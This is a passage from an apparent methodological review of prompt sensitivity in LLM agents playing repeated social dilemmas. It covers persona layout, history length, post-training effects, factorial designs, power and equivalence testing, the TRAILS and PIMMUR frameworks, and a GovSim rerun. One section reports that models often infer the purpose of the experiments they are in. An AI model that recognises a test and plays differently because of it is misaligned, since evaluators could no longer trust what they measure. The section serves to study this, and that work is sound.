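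In self-play, by contrast, agents with the tabular persona cooperated in 97% of rounds. Even if all their defections had come in round 1, at least 70% of their opening moves would have been cooperative. They chose these moves before anyone had moved, so feedback can't explain the difference.

Before the first move, the prompts differ only in whether they describe the opponent as a fixed policy or as another model. If the persona includes an instruction to look for exploitable patterns, the agent could easily treat these two opponents differently. The payoff figure comes from the May paper, whose results differ slightly from the October ones, but not by enough to remove a gap this large.

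A therefore combines the effect of interaction with the effect of describing the opponent differently. The positive values may also include some of this description effect. Giving agents the same neutral description of the opponent in both settings would remove the problem, but the agents would then know less about whom they face.

### The layout of the history

An agent receives feedback through the history in its prompt, so how that history is presented might matter. Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and the canonical rules, and showed the earlier rounds either as a table or as sentences, such as one stating what each player chose in round 1. They tested both layouts with and without summary statistics such as cooperation rates, total payoffs and counts of joint outcomes.

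The effects in self-play were much smaller than the effects of the persona's layout. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two of the four versions.

| Model | Largest difference in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | No |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | No |

GPT-5.2 cooperated most with a plain table and least with plain sentences. Adding statistics to the sentences raised its cooperation by 1.8 points, while adding them to the table lowered it by 1.3.

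Gemini's difference is more than twice as large as GPT-5.2's, but its runs varied too much for the researchers to rule out chance. Thirty runs therefore don't show that Gemini is unaffected by the layout of the history.

Gemini's result also shows a weakness in A. The same pair of histories gives S_fixed = 0.018 and S_self = 0.138, and the interval for A is 0.032 to 0.200, so the study classifies the effect as amplified, even though the effect in self-play isn't distinguishable from zero. A compares the sizes of effects without their signs, so random variation always counts as a positive effect. When self-play varies more from run to run, A therefore tends to be positive even if the prompt does nothing. The study also reports 48 intervals for A without adjusting them for multiple comparisons, so a few would exclude zero by chance. These two problems cast doubt on the small values of A but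 not on the large persona effects.

A ten-round game is a weak test of how the history's layout affects an agent, because the history never exceeds nine entries. An agent that must find one defection in an 80-round history might do better with a table than with 80 sentences.

### The length of the history

The amount of history an agent sees can matter far more than its layout. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play copies of themselves in four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99%, and the agents could see between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds. They ran each setting three times.

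In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher however many past rounds the model could see. In the other 18, it declined as the visible history grew, usually after peaking at five rounds or fewer. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. The researchers call this decline the "memory curse".

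They attribute it to a feedback loop like the one in the worked example. A stray defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in the prompt until they fall outside the window. Two peaceful rounds clear the record when the window is two rounds long, but with a window of 80, the agents would have to cooperate for 80 rounds with the old defections still in view. Even with a short window, one of the agents has to cooperate first to end the feud, because each retaliation adds a new defection to the record.

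A longer history also makes the prompt longer, which could confuse a model whatever the history contains. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues replaced the real records with invented records of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially, so length alone can't account for the decline. A sensible player would also cooperate more with a partner who had always cooperated, so this result doesn't show that the models misuse their memory.

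The researchers then trained Mistral-7B further on written reasoning about long-term consequences, taken from public goods games. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 points across the four games, three of which were not in the training examples. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning rather than the move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so it is unclear whether the model learned to think ahead or just to cooperate.

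These effects are much larger than the 6.2-point change in GPT-5.2's cooperation when the layout of the history changed, but the comparison is loose because the models, games and numbers of rounds all differ. Also, turning a table into sentences preserves the game, whereas hiding old rounds removes information and may give even a player who reasons perfectly grounds to act differently. A longer history does not always reduce cooperation. In the experiment by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 went back to cooperating with a constant defector when it saw the whole history.

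### What later training adds

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the memory curse comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The study used seven families of small open-weight models, each at three stages: a base version trained only to predict text, a version after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each of the 21 versions played seven games for 200 rounds, with either the last two or the last forty rounds visible.

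The table shows how cooperation changed when the visible history grew from two rounds to forty, averaged over the six games with two moves.

| Stage | Average change in points | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 | 7 of 7 |

Most of the difference had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. At that stage the decline was 6.9 points larger than in the base versions, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only seven families (95% interval about 0.2 to 13.7 points). The last stage added another 2.8 points, which could be due to chance.

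Later training may make models less forgiving, or it may make them respond more to everything in the prompt. With forty rounds visible, the base versions' cooperation in the public goods game fell by only about 3 points as contributing became more costly, compared with about 10 points in the later versions. A model that responds little to payoffs may also respond little to history, in which case its steady behavior would not be evidence of patience.

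Each version of the model produces a different history in self-play, so the researchers also gave the later versions fixed records to respond to. They asked for a single decision in the public goods game, with the records of earlier games either shown or hidden. When the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, showing the records lowered contributions by 16.3 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22.0 after the last training stage. Feedback within the test can't have caused these drops, because there was no second decision. Feedback in repeated play could enlarge this response to the records. However, hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may have affected the results.

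Showing the records lowered average contributions by 15.7 and 12.0 points even when the prompt announced that the round was the last, although keeping one's money then earns more regardless of what anyone did before. The results varied widely between model families, especially after the last stage of training.

*COOPSHIFT* also compares repeated play with one-shot decisions, in which the prompt mentions neither a past nor a future. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to give everyone the benefit, models from the last stage volunteered 2.7 points more often than the fine-tuned ones in one-shot decisions, but 7.3 points less often in repeated play with forty visible rounds. One-shot results would therefore have wrongly suggested that the last-stage models cooperate more in repeated play. The gap moved in the same direction in all seven families.

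## Designing and analysing a robustness check

Most experiments on prompt sensitivity change one part of the prompt at a time. Ye and colleagues, for example, varied the layout of the persona and the wording of the rules separately, so their results can't show whether a bulleted persona would still make GPT-5.2 defect if the rules described defection as exploitation. An experiment that tests combinations of the two can show this. It also gives more information from the same number of runs, because each run can be used in several comparisons.

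### From a claim to a set of prompts

A robustness check needs a claim definite enough to fail. "This model is cooperative" is too vague, but "two copies of this model cooperate in at least 80% of rounds in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma" will do. The rest of the preparation can follow these steps:

1. List the payoff-preserving changes that a reasonable researcher could have made to the prompt.
2. Ask at least two people who haven't seen any results to read each version. They should write down the payoff table, the number of rounds, what each player knows and what the prompt asks the player to aim for. If their answers differ between versions, rewrite or drop the version at fault. Such readers would probably have questioned the word "safer" in the risk wording, and Arabic and Chinese readers could have caught the faulty goal sentences in the payoff-scaling experiment of Han and colleagues.
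3. Decide which combinations of the remaining versions to run.
4. Randomise which label stands for cooperation and which move comes first. Gao and Raffo called the moves Blue and Yellow to reduce framing effects, but in the prompt they print, Blue is the cooperative move and also comes first. Qwen 2.5's perfect cooperation in their study could therefore be a habit of choosing the first option. The labels should stay the same within a run, so that the history remains readable. In self-play, each agent needs its own random draw, because two copies that favour the first option would otherwise always match.
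5. Run the same prompts on several models and report each model separately.
6. Before the main runs, write down the outcome measure, the planned comparisons, the number of runs and the treatment of unreadable replies. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which uses AI agents to re-examine 324 papers, applies a strict version of this rule. An agent must fix the list of alternative analyses before any agent estimates one, so that no agent can choose an analysis for its result.

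### Crossing the factors

Suppose the list contains three stories about the game, two persona layouts, two goal sentences and three answer formats. The goal sentences should express the same goal in different words, such as "maximize your total points" and "earn as many points as you can".

A fully crossed design runs every combination, here 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 versions of the prompt, or cells. With 30 runs per cell, ten rounds per run and two agents, it takes 36 × 30 × 10 × 2 = 21,600 calls per model, not counting retries.

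Of the 1,080 runs, 540 use a prose persona and 540 use a bulleted one. The same runs also let researchers compare the stories, goals and answer formats, and detect interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. For instance, a bulleted persona might lower cooperation by 40 points in a story about rival firms but by only 5 in a story about neighbours.

A researcher who can't run all 36 cells can run half of them by splitting the four versions of the prompt into two sets. In set X, the prose prompt uses goal sentence 1 and the bulleted prompt uses goal sentence 2. In set Y, the goal sentences are swapped. The table shows which set to run for each story and answer format.

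| | One word | JSON, choice first | JSON, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain game** | X | X | Y |
| **Rival firms** | X | Y | X |
| **Neighbours** | Y | X | Y |

This fractional design has 18 cells and takes 10,800 calls. Each story and each answer format still appears as often with prose as with bullets, and equally often with each goal sentence. A regression can correct for the slight imbalance between the five Xs and the four Ys.

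This smaller design cannot isolate the interaction between layout and goal sentence. Each combination of story and answer format is tested with only X or only Y, so a difference between the two sets could equally come from an interaction between story and format. The estimated effect of the layout is also less reliable if the effect of the goal sentence varies a lot between stories and formats.

When the list of choices is longer, a researcher can draw a random version of the prompt for each run. Adding two history layouts, two sets of labels and two orders of the moves would raise the number of cells from 36 to 288, and a full design with 30 runs in each would take 172,800 calls. Spreading the original 1,080 runs over 288 cells leaves fewer than four per cell, which is too few to describe any single prompt. But each persona layout would still appear in about 540 runs, so the estimate of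 its average effect would be nearly as precise as before. The researcher could also still measure interactions between two choices, but would probably miss a combination of four or five choices that made the model behave oddly.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Thirty runs of ten rounds produce 300 moves by each agent, but these aren't 300 independent observations. One early defection can lead to nine more rounds of defection, all in the same run. Let ρ be the within-run correlation, meaning the share of the variance that lies between runs and not within them. With m rounds per run, clustering inflates the variance of the average by a factor called the design effect,

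1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits this formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With ten rounds and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 300 rounds carry about as much information as 300 / 5.5 ≈ 55 independent ones. Treating all 300 as independent would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

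Longer games add hardly any information. At the same correlation, 30 runs of 100 rounds produce 3,000 rounds, which carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. The gain could be somewhat larger in practice, because distant rounds are usually less alike than neighbouring ones, but money is much better spent on more runs than on more rounds.

The loss can be large in real data too. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, the correlation within a prompt was only 0.258. With 20 observations per prompt, the study's 2,400 observations were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

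The simplest remedy is to calculate one cooperation rate per run, averaging the two agents in self-play, and compare these rates. Researchers who want to analyse individual moves, perhaps to study how agents respond to a defection, can instead use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models.

Runs that share a wording also form a cluster. Thirty runs with one story about friends are a sample of only one such story, so the analysis has to count texts as well as runs.

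### How many runs to make

Let s be the standard deviation of cooperation rates between runs, and n the number of runs per condition. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n).

If s is 0.3, 30 runs per condition can detect a difference of about 22 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 141 runs per condition, and 5 points about 565. In the 36-cell design, each persona layout has 540 runs, enough to detect an average effect of about 5 points. Interactions need more data, so the same design can detect an interaction between layout and goal sentence only if the layout's effect differs by at least about 10 points between the two sentences.

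The value of s has to come from a pilot or an earlier experiment. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out that calculating power afterwards from the observed effect, as some researchers do, adds no information to the p-value. The paper instead reports the smallest effect that its experiment could reliably have detected, which is more useful to a reader interpreting a null result.

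A standard deviation of 0.3 may be too low for self-play, where feedback can push runs towards full cooperation or full defection. If agents cooperated in every round of 23% of runs and defected in every round of the rest, the standard deviation would be 0.42. Thirty runs per condition would then be enough to detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more.

Such bimodal results also make the average misleading. For example, every run under one prompt might have 50% cooperation, while under another prompt half the runs have 100% and half have 0%. The means are equal, so a test that compares them would not detect the difference. The Mann–Whitney test used in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* would also miss it, because it checks whether runs under one prompt tend to rank higher than runs under the other. A plot with one dot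 per run would show the difference, as would the share of runs in which cooperation broke down. To compare means without assuming a bell-shaped distribution, a researcher can shuffle the condition labels among the runs, as Han and colleagues did with their payoff scales.

Another problem is that the 36 cells form 630 pairs of prompts, so testing every pair at the 5% level would give about 32 significant results even if no wording had any effect. Comparing the levels of each factor instead requires only eight planned comparisons: three between stories, three between answer formats, one between layouts and one between goal sentences.

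Even eight tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison it runs, not just those a researcher might want to report. With the correction, detecting a 10-point difference at the strictest of the eight thresholds takes about 230 runs per condition instead of 141.

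### What a shared seed matches

Ye and colleagues use the same seeds for both runs in a pair. These seeds fix the harness's random choices, but they control the sampling of the model's replies only if the API accepts a seed and the harness passes one on.

Using the same seed with two different prompts wouldn't match the runs in the way that testing the same person twice does. A different prompt changes the model's probabilities for each token, and once two replies diverge, so do the histories that follow. In self-play, where both players are models, a shared seed may match the runs on almost nothing that matters.

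Researchers can check in their data whether pairing reduces the number of runs needed. If s is the standard deviation of cooperation rates across runs in each condition, and r is the correlation between the rates of paired runs, the standard deviation of the paired differences is s√(2(1 − r)). Compared with unpaired runs, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed, while a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged.

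A fixed seed can help others reproduce a run, but the 30 runs in a condition need 30 different seeds. If the API applies the seed, reusing one seed could produce 30 copies of the same run. Setting the temperature to zero can cause the same problem.

### Reporting all the results

A researcher who runs 36 versions of a prompt should report all 36 results. This practice resembles multiverse analysis in statistics, which repeats one analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying such analyses, attributes the definition to Steegen and colleagues (2016). Each new prompt version needs new runs because the prompt is chosen before the data are collected, but later choices, such as how to count unreadable replies, can multiply the number of analyses without more model calls.

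A specification curve shows the results in one figure. The upper panel plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with their confidence intervals, and marks below each estimate show the choices that produced it. If the estimates for bulleted personas cluster at the low end, a reader can easily see it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) draws such a curve for 4,392 analyses of one question about immigration and welfare.

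*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows that an average can hide large differences between test setups. Cummins had language models answer two psychological questionnaires in place of 85 real people, using 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail and way of presenting the questions. The people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated samples had an average correlation of 0.21, close to the human figure, but individual combinations produced correlations from −0.40 to 0.78. Chance explains part of this spread, but if the combinations were equivalent, more than 200 samples of 85 would span a range of only roughly 0.6, about half of what Cummins found.

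Combinations that matched people well on one measure often did badly on another. A researcher who tunes a prompt until the agent's cooperation rate looks human therefore has little reason to expect the agent to respond to betrayal as people do.

Chance also widens the range of cell averages in a game experiment. If runs within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.3 (30 percentage points) and each cell has 30 runs, each average has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The highest and lowest of 36 cells would then typically differ by about 23 points even if the wording had no effect. Subtracting s²/n from the variance of the cell averages, where s is the standard deviation within a cell and n is the number of runs per cell, and taking the square root gives an estimate of the real spread. If the averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, the estimate is about 10.7 points.

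The researcher might then report that cooperation averaged 61% across 36 prompts, with a standard deviation of 11 points after removing sampling noise, and that it was above 50% in 29 of them. The last figure depends on which prompts the researcher listed, because adding ten trivial rewordings of a favourable prompt would raise it. Showing the results for each factor guards against this.

Some findings can survive a change in wording. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) repeated part of its experiments with the same payoffs in a story about a chief executive making financial decisions, and the gaps it had found in models' ability to infer an opponent's strategy remained. However, this is only one alternative story, and a qualitative finding is easier to preserve than a particular cooperation rate.

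### Evidence on testing tactics

Researchers can also try to standardise the test. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published experiments and found that the experiments differed widely in temperature, personas, incentives and answer formats, and that only four reported how many replies were invalid. They then measured how several such choices affected GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 100 simulations per condition.

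In one task, the models made 25 decisions about dividing points, either between two accounts or between themselves and someone else. An index from 0 to 1 measured how consistent the choices were with a stable set of preferences. Personas did not significantly affect the score. Asking for all 25 decisions in a single prompt, instead of one at a time, lowered Qwen's score from 0.980 to 0.739 in the version with two accounts, and Llama's from 0.968 to 0.756 in the version with another person. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed.

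The models also played games such as the Ultimatum Game and a public goods game. Personas did matter in these games, significantly changing 35.7% of the results. Occupations had an effect more often than traits such as age or gender. Replacing an open answer with a list of 21 options significantly changed 55% of the results.

Wang and colleagues recommend using the default temperature with a fixed seed, leaving out personas unless the research question requires them, stating the usual payment rule, adding examples and comprehension questions to complex tasks, putting multiple questions in a continuing conversation, letting the model answer freely where possible, and reporting the share of invalid replies. Most of this advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from individual decisions and the first round of each game, so it doesn't show how these tactics affect repeated play. Open answers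 are also less useful in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two moves. And if every laboratory used the same recommended prompt, their results would be easier to compare but could all share the same quirk.

The percentages also need care, because they count every significant result, however small the effect. Switching to a single prompt significantly affected consistency in six of eight tests, or 75%. Two of those six effects were too small to matter, with GPT-4o's consistency rising from 0.994 to 1.000 and DeepSeek's from 0.999 to 1.000.

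### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that wording is unimportant, because too few runs or noisy play may have hidden a large effect. To show robustness, a researcher has to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

An equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. If the margin is 10 percentage points, the researcher tests whether the true difference is above −10 and, separately, whether it is below +10, each at the 5% level. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10.

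With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 30 runs per condition, the interval extends about 13 points on either side of the estimate, so even two prompts with identical average cooperation would fail the test. If the true difference is zero, about 155 runs per condition give an 80% chance of passing. If it is 3 points, about 227 are needed. With 155 runs per condition, an observed difference of 3 points has an interval from −2.6 to 8.6 and passes. An observed difference of 6 points has an interval from 0.4 to 11.6 and fails, but an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level wouldn't find it significant either, so the result is inconclusive.

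Two results from Ye and colleagues show how much statistical significance can differ from practical importance. DeepSeek's 1.3-point drop with a bulleted persona was statistically significant, so a symmetric 95% interval around it excludes zero and can't extend beyond a drop of about 2.7 points. The two layouts would therefore pass a test that requires the whole interval to lie within 10 points of zero. Gemini's 13.8-point response to how its history was presented was not significant, but it would fail the same test because any interval centred on 13.8 extends beyond 10 points.

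The margin should follow from the claim. If a model cooperates in 95% of rounds under the baseline prompt and the claim is that it cooperates in at least 80%, the margin is a drop of 15 points. Ye and colleagues advise researchers to register a margin before looking at the results. They set none for their own Prisoner's Dilemma, so they couldn't decide whether a 6.2-point change in GPT-5.2's behaviour when the history was laid out differently undermined the claim of stable cooperation.

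A claim that a model is robust to several rewordings requires it to pass the test for every one. Because all the tests must pass, they need no further correction for multiple comparisons, but a robust model is more likely to fail by chance. With eight independent comparisons, each with an 80% chance of passing, a perfectly robust model would pass them all only 17% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all eight to 80% requires about a 97% chance on each, which takes roughly 260 runs per condition.

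## What to report and how strong a claim the evidence allows

A model can pass an equivalence test for every wording a researcher tried and still behave differently under an untested one. Readers therefore need to know what the researcher varied, what stayed fixed and how broadly the conclusion is meant to apply. Ye and colleagues offer a checklist of things to vary and a procedure for matching the conclusion to the results.

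### A checklist of things to vary

The checklist, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), separates changes in how a fixed set-up is presented to the model from changes to the set-up itself. It has five dimensions of presentation and eight of design. The table gives an example of each for a repeated game.

| Dimension | Example in a repeated game |
|---|---|
| **Presentation** | |
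| Representational format | Persona as prose or as a table |
| Instruction hierarchy | Rules in the system prompt or in the user message |
| Linguistic framing | Defecting described as exploiting |
| Context representation | History as a table or as sentences |
| Interaction sequencing | Which agent the program queries first |
| **Set-up** | |
| Model substrate | A different model or temperature |
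| Agent specification | A generous persona in place of a competitive one |
| Internal state and cognition | A written belief about the opponent, updated each round |
| Memory and temporality | The last ten rounds or all of them |
| Interaction protocol | Messages before each move |
| Intervention design | A moderator who warns defectors |
| Environment structure | Players on a grid or on an uneven network |
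| Population and scale | Four players or 64 |

Ye and colleagues also count the output schema (such as free text, a short reply or JSON with a rationale) as part of representational format. But they kept it fixed in their Prisoner's Dilemma, with the action before the reason, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.2 would still defect under the bulleted persona if it reasoned first.

They misclassify some of their examples of presentation and set-up. They count showing only the last three turns as a change of presentation, although it removes information that a player might need. They also list turn order under both headings, but who goes first is part of the game if one player sees the other's move before choosing. Checking whether the players, actions, information and payoffs stay the same is safer than relying on the headings.

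TRAILS leaves out measurement, which Ye and colleagues treat as a later stage. This works for a score computed after the simulation ends, but in a repeated game the parser's fallback rule can change later moves, so an audit should also cover the parser.

### From a claim to a verdict

The procedure, the Social Simulation Audit Card, has five steps:

1. State the claim, its purpose and the property that has to survive, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a tolerance.
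2. Classify each planned change as one of presentation or set-up, and decide whether it is context-relevant, meaning that it has a counterpart in human behaviour or social theory.
3. Before seeing any results, register the baseline, the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for saying that the claim survived.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and whether the claim met the criterion.
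5. Give one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim meets the criterion under every change tested, with enough coverage and precision |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds under only some of the context-relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | A context-irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests cover too little or are too imprecise |

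The claim "GPT-5.2 agents cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma" fails at the first step because it doesn't say how much cooperation would count. A researcher could sharpen it to "two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate in at least 80% of rounds over ten rounds". But the agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written in bullet points. Ye and colleagues classify persona layout as context-irrelevant, so their verdict on the claim is "implementation-sensitive".

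The agents cooperated in 97% of rounds when a table gave them the same commands as the bullets, so the harsher verdict stands unless the table's row labels count as new content. Without that result, a defender of the claim could argue that the bullets also change the persona's content, which would soften the verdict to scope-limited.

The wording of the rules is a relevant part of the context and affects cooperation, so the claim should include that wording. The persona result decides the overall verdict, because one failure of this kind is enough, but the verdict applies only to GPT-5.2 in this game. The same data do support a different claim, that GPT-5.2's cooperation in this game depends heavily on how its persona is written out.

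The criterion has to be set before the results are seen, as the researchers' other case study illustrates. They simulated a social network and asked whether it formed echo chambers, in which people interact mostly with others who share their opinion. In May 2026, they called the claim scope-limited, because the share of such interactions was below one half in the least clustered starting network (46%) and above it in the other two (about 54%). In October, they called it inconclusive, because they had not specified what would count as an echo chamber. The October verdict is sounder, because even a natural threshold like one half makes a weak test when it is chosen after the results are seen.

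### How much evidence a claim needs

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, the same researchers arrange claims on a ladder. The examples here are for repeated games.

| Claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | "Some agents hold a grudge for many rounds, which is worth studying." | The result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model |
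| Mechanism | "Agents cooperate because they expect retaliation." | The result survives plausible alternatives for the persona, memory, interaction, environment and measurement |
| Policy | "Showing sellers' records will reduce cheating in an online market." | The broadest coverage and the greatest precision |

They also ask for a stronger audit when the simulation is more open-ended or the stakes are higher. A Prisoner's Dilemma is among the easier cases because its rules and payoffs are fixed.

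The ladder is sensible, but rewording the prompt can't by itself support a claim about a mechanism. An agent might cooperate out of habit in 95% of rounds under a hundred differently worded prompts. To show that it cooperates because it expects retaliation, a researcher has to find that cooperation falls when retaliation is ruled out, for example by telling the agent that its opponent can't see its moves.

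Tests of an agent before deployment don't fit neatly on the ladder either. The claim "This purchasing agent, with this prompt, doesn't exploit suppliers who cooperate" is narrow but has high stakes. Testing it requires few alternative personas, since the company has already chosen one, but many runs and many kinds of supplier.

Since no study can vary everything, the researchers suggest starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism. For a claim about stable cooperation, they would test the persona's layout and the wording of the rules before the layout of the history. This order fits their results, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that one cannot tell which dimensions matter without auditing them. Few people would have guessed that bullet points mattered more than moral language, so a small pilot that varies everything at random is a better guide than intuition.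 The researchers also suggest trying more than two versions along each dimension and testing several model families before writing about "LLM agents" in general.

### Objections to auditing

The same paper answers three objections. One is that every empirical method is sensitive to something. Surveys, for example, depend on the wording of their questions, and conventional simulations depend on their starting values. The researchers agree, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this, so simulations with language models need their own. I find this convincing. Participants are expensive, so experimenters who study people often have to settle for one wording, whereas an LLM agent will play the same game under another wording within minutes. But the researchers also describe the space of possible prompts as high-dimensional and opaque, so no audit can cover all of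 it, and a result can only be called robust to the versions that were tested.

A more serious objection is that language models aren't people, so simulations should only suggest hypotheses about human behaviour. The reply is that researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies, and a result that survives an audit deserves more weight than one that doesn't, even if it remains weaker than evidence from people.

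Using simulations this way isn't justified just because people already do it. A robust result is a better candidate for an experiment with people, which is close to what the critics asked for, but robustness doesn't make an agent resemble a person. The critics' objection doesn't apply when the claim is about the language models themselves, as it is for anyone who plans to deploy them.

The last objection is that audits cost too much. The researchers answer that weak claims need only light audits, that laboratories can concentrate on the likeliest problems, and that reporting what went untested is useful in itself. This answer is enough for matrix games, where thirty self-play runs of ten rounds take 600 short calls to a model. It is weakest for open-ended simulations, for which the researchers want the strongest audits. Thirty runs of the social-network simulation, in which about 30 of the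 100 agents act in each of 15 rounds, take about 13,500 calls. A small laboratory that can't afford such an audit should make a weaker claim.

### Checking the design against claims about people

An audit shows whether a result holds when the simulation changes. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the study's design could have supported a claim about human society at all. PIMMUR is an acronym of the paper's six principles. A version dated September 2026 applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers, including 104 on social dilemmas and other strategic games. The table shows how often the studies complied.

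| Principle | Requirement | Strategic games | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, outlook or model | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other, not to statistics from the researcher | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update an internal state | 86.8% | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the result | 45.7% | 46.7% |
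| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the experiment is about | 17.3% | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data, not just with theory | 32.3% | 36.1% |

91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 met all six. The compliance rates in the table exclude studies that reported too little to judge, so the true rates are probably lower.

To test unawareness, Zhou and colleagues gave six models released in 2026 the studies' instructions and asked them to infer the purpose of each simulation. The models were right in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 91% for public goods and shared-resource games. Older models in an earlier pilot were right in 50.8% of cases, and Zhou and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the problem grows with capability. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the difference could also come from the choice of studies.

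A model may also recognise an experiment when asked about it without playing differently because of it. Ong's results differ from Robinson and Burden's on whether recognition affects play, so I would treat recognition as a reason to run a disguised version, not to discard the result.

The six principles and the Audit Card cover different faults. Zhou and colleagues would probably object to a persona that tells agents to look for "exploitable patterns" in a study of whether cooperation arises spontaneously, and changing the format would not reveal that problem. A study could also meet all six principles and still get its result because of a formatting choice such as a bulleted list. Zhou and colleagues limit their criticism to claims about human society, so a company testing its own agent can ignore realism and diverse profiles. It might even want two identical agents, if that is what it plans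 to deploy.

### What an independent rerun can confirm

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues reported that only the largest models, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, could keep a shared resource going for the full 12 months simulated on their platform, GovSim. They also reported that weaker models lasted longer when the prompt encouraged them to ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which they call universalization.

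Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing version, in which five agents share a lake. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what the others took, and talk. The table gives the average number of months before collapse, out of 12. The last column gives results for a new scenario, in which five housemates have to remove trash before the house becomes unlivable. GPT-4o-mini was not in the original study.

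| Model | Fishing | Fishing with universalization | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |

The first two columns of results support both original claims. These results come from three runs per set-up in one of the three original scenarios, because Curvo and colleagues had only about 70 hours of computing time. Three runs are enough to distinguish a model that always lasts one month from one that always lasts 12, but not to show that a model is reliable. A group with only a 37% chance of surviving each run would still survive all three about 5% of the time.

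Publishing code doesn't guarantee that other researchers can run it. In their rerun, Curvo and colleagues found outdated dependencies and broken set-up files, and the original researchers repaired the files after hearing from them. Curvo and colleagues later found a bug in the original team's code for mixing different models.

A rerun with the original prompts can confirm a result without confirming its explanation. The universalization sentence tells each agent that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount, so it also gives the agent the sustainable catch. GPT-4o agents already kept the fish stock from collapsing without this sentence, but adding it raised their average catch from 71 to 116 tons each, close to the maximum of 120. It looks as if the agents had been too cautious until they were given the limit. Testing a prompt that states the sustainable catch without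 mentioning everyone else would show whether universalization adds anything beyond that number.

The trash scenario casts doubt on the claim about model size, because several small models that emptied the lake almost immediately kept the house habitable all year. Curvo and colleagues describe the two scenarios as mathematically equivalent and suggest that models, like people, try harder to avoid losses. They also note that agents discussed taking turns only in the trash scenario, perhaps because housemates usually share chores that way.

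A simpler explanation may be that the agents split whatever is available equally, without considering the consequences. In the fishing scenario, the GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake. In the trash scenario, an equal split would leave the house clean. The same rule could therefore produce failure at fishing and success with the trash, whatever the agents' attitude to losses.

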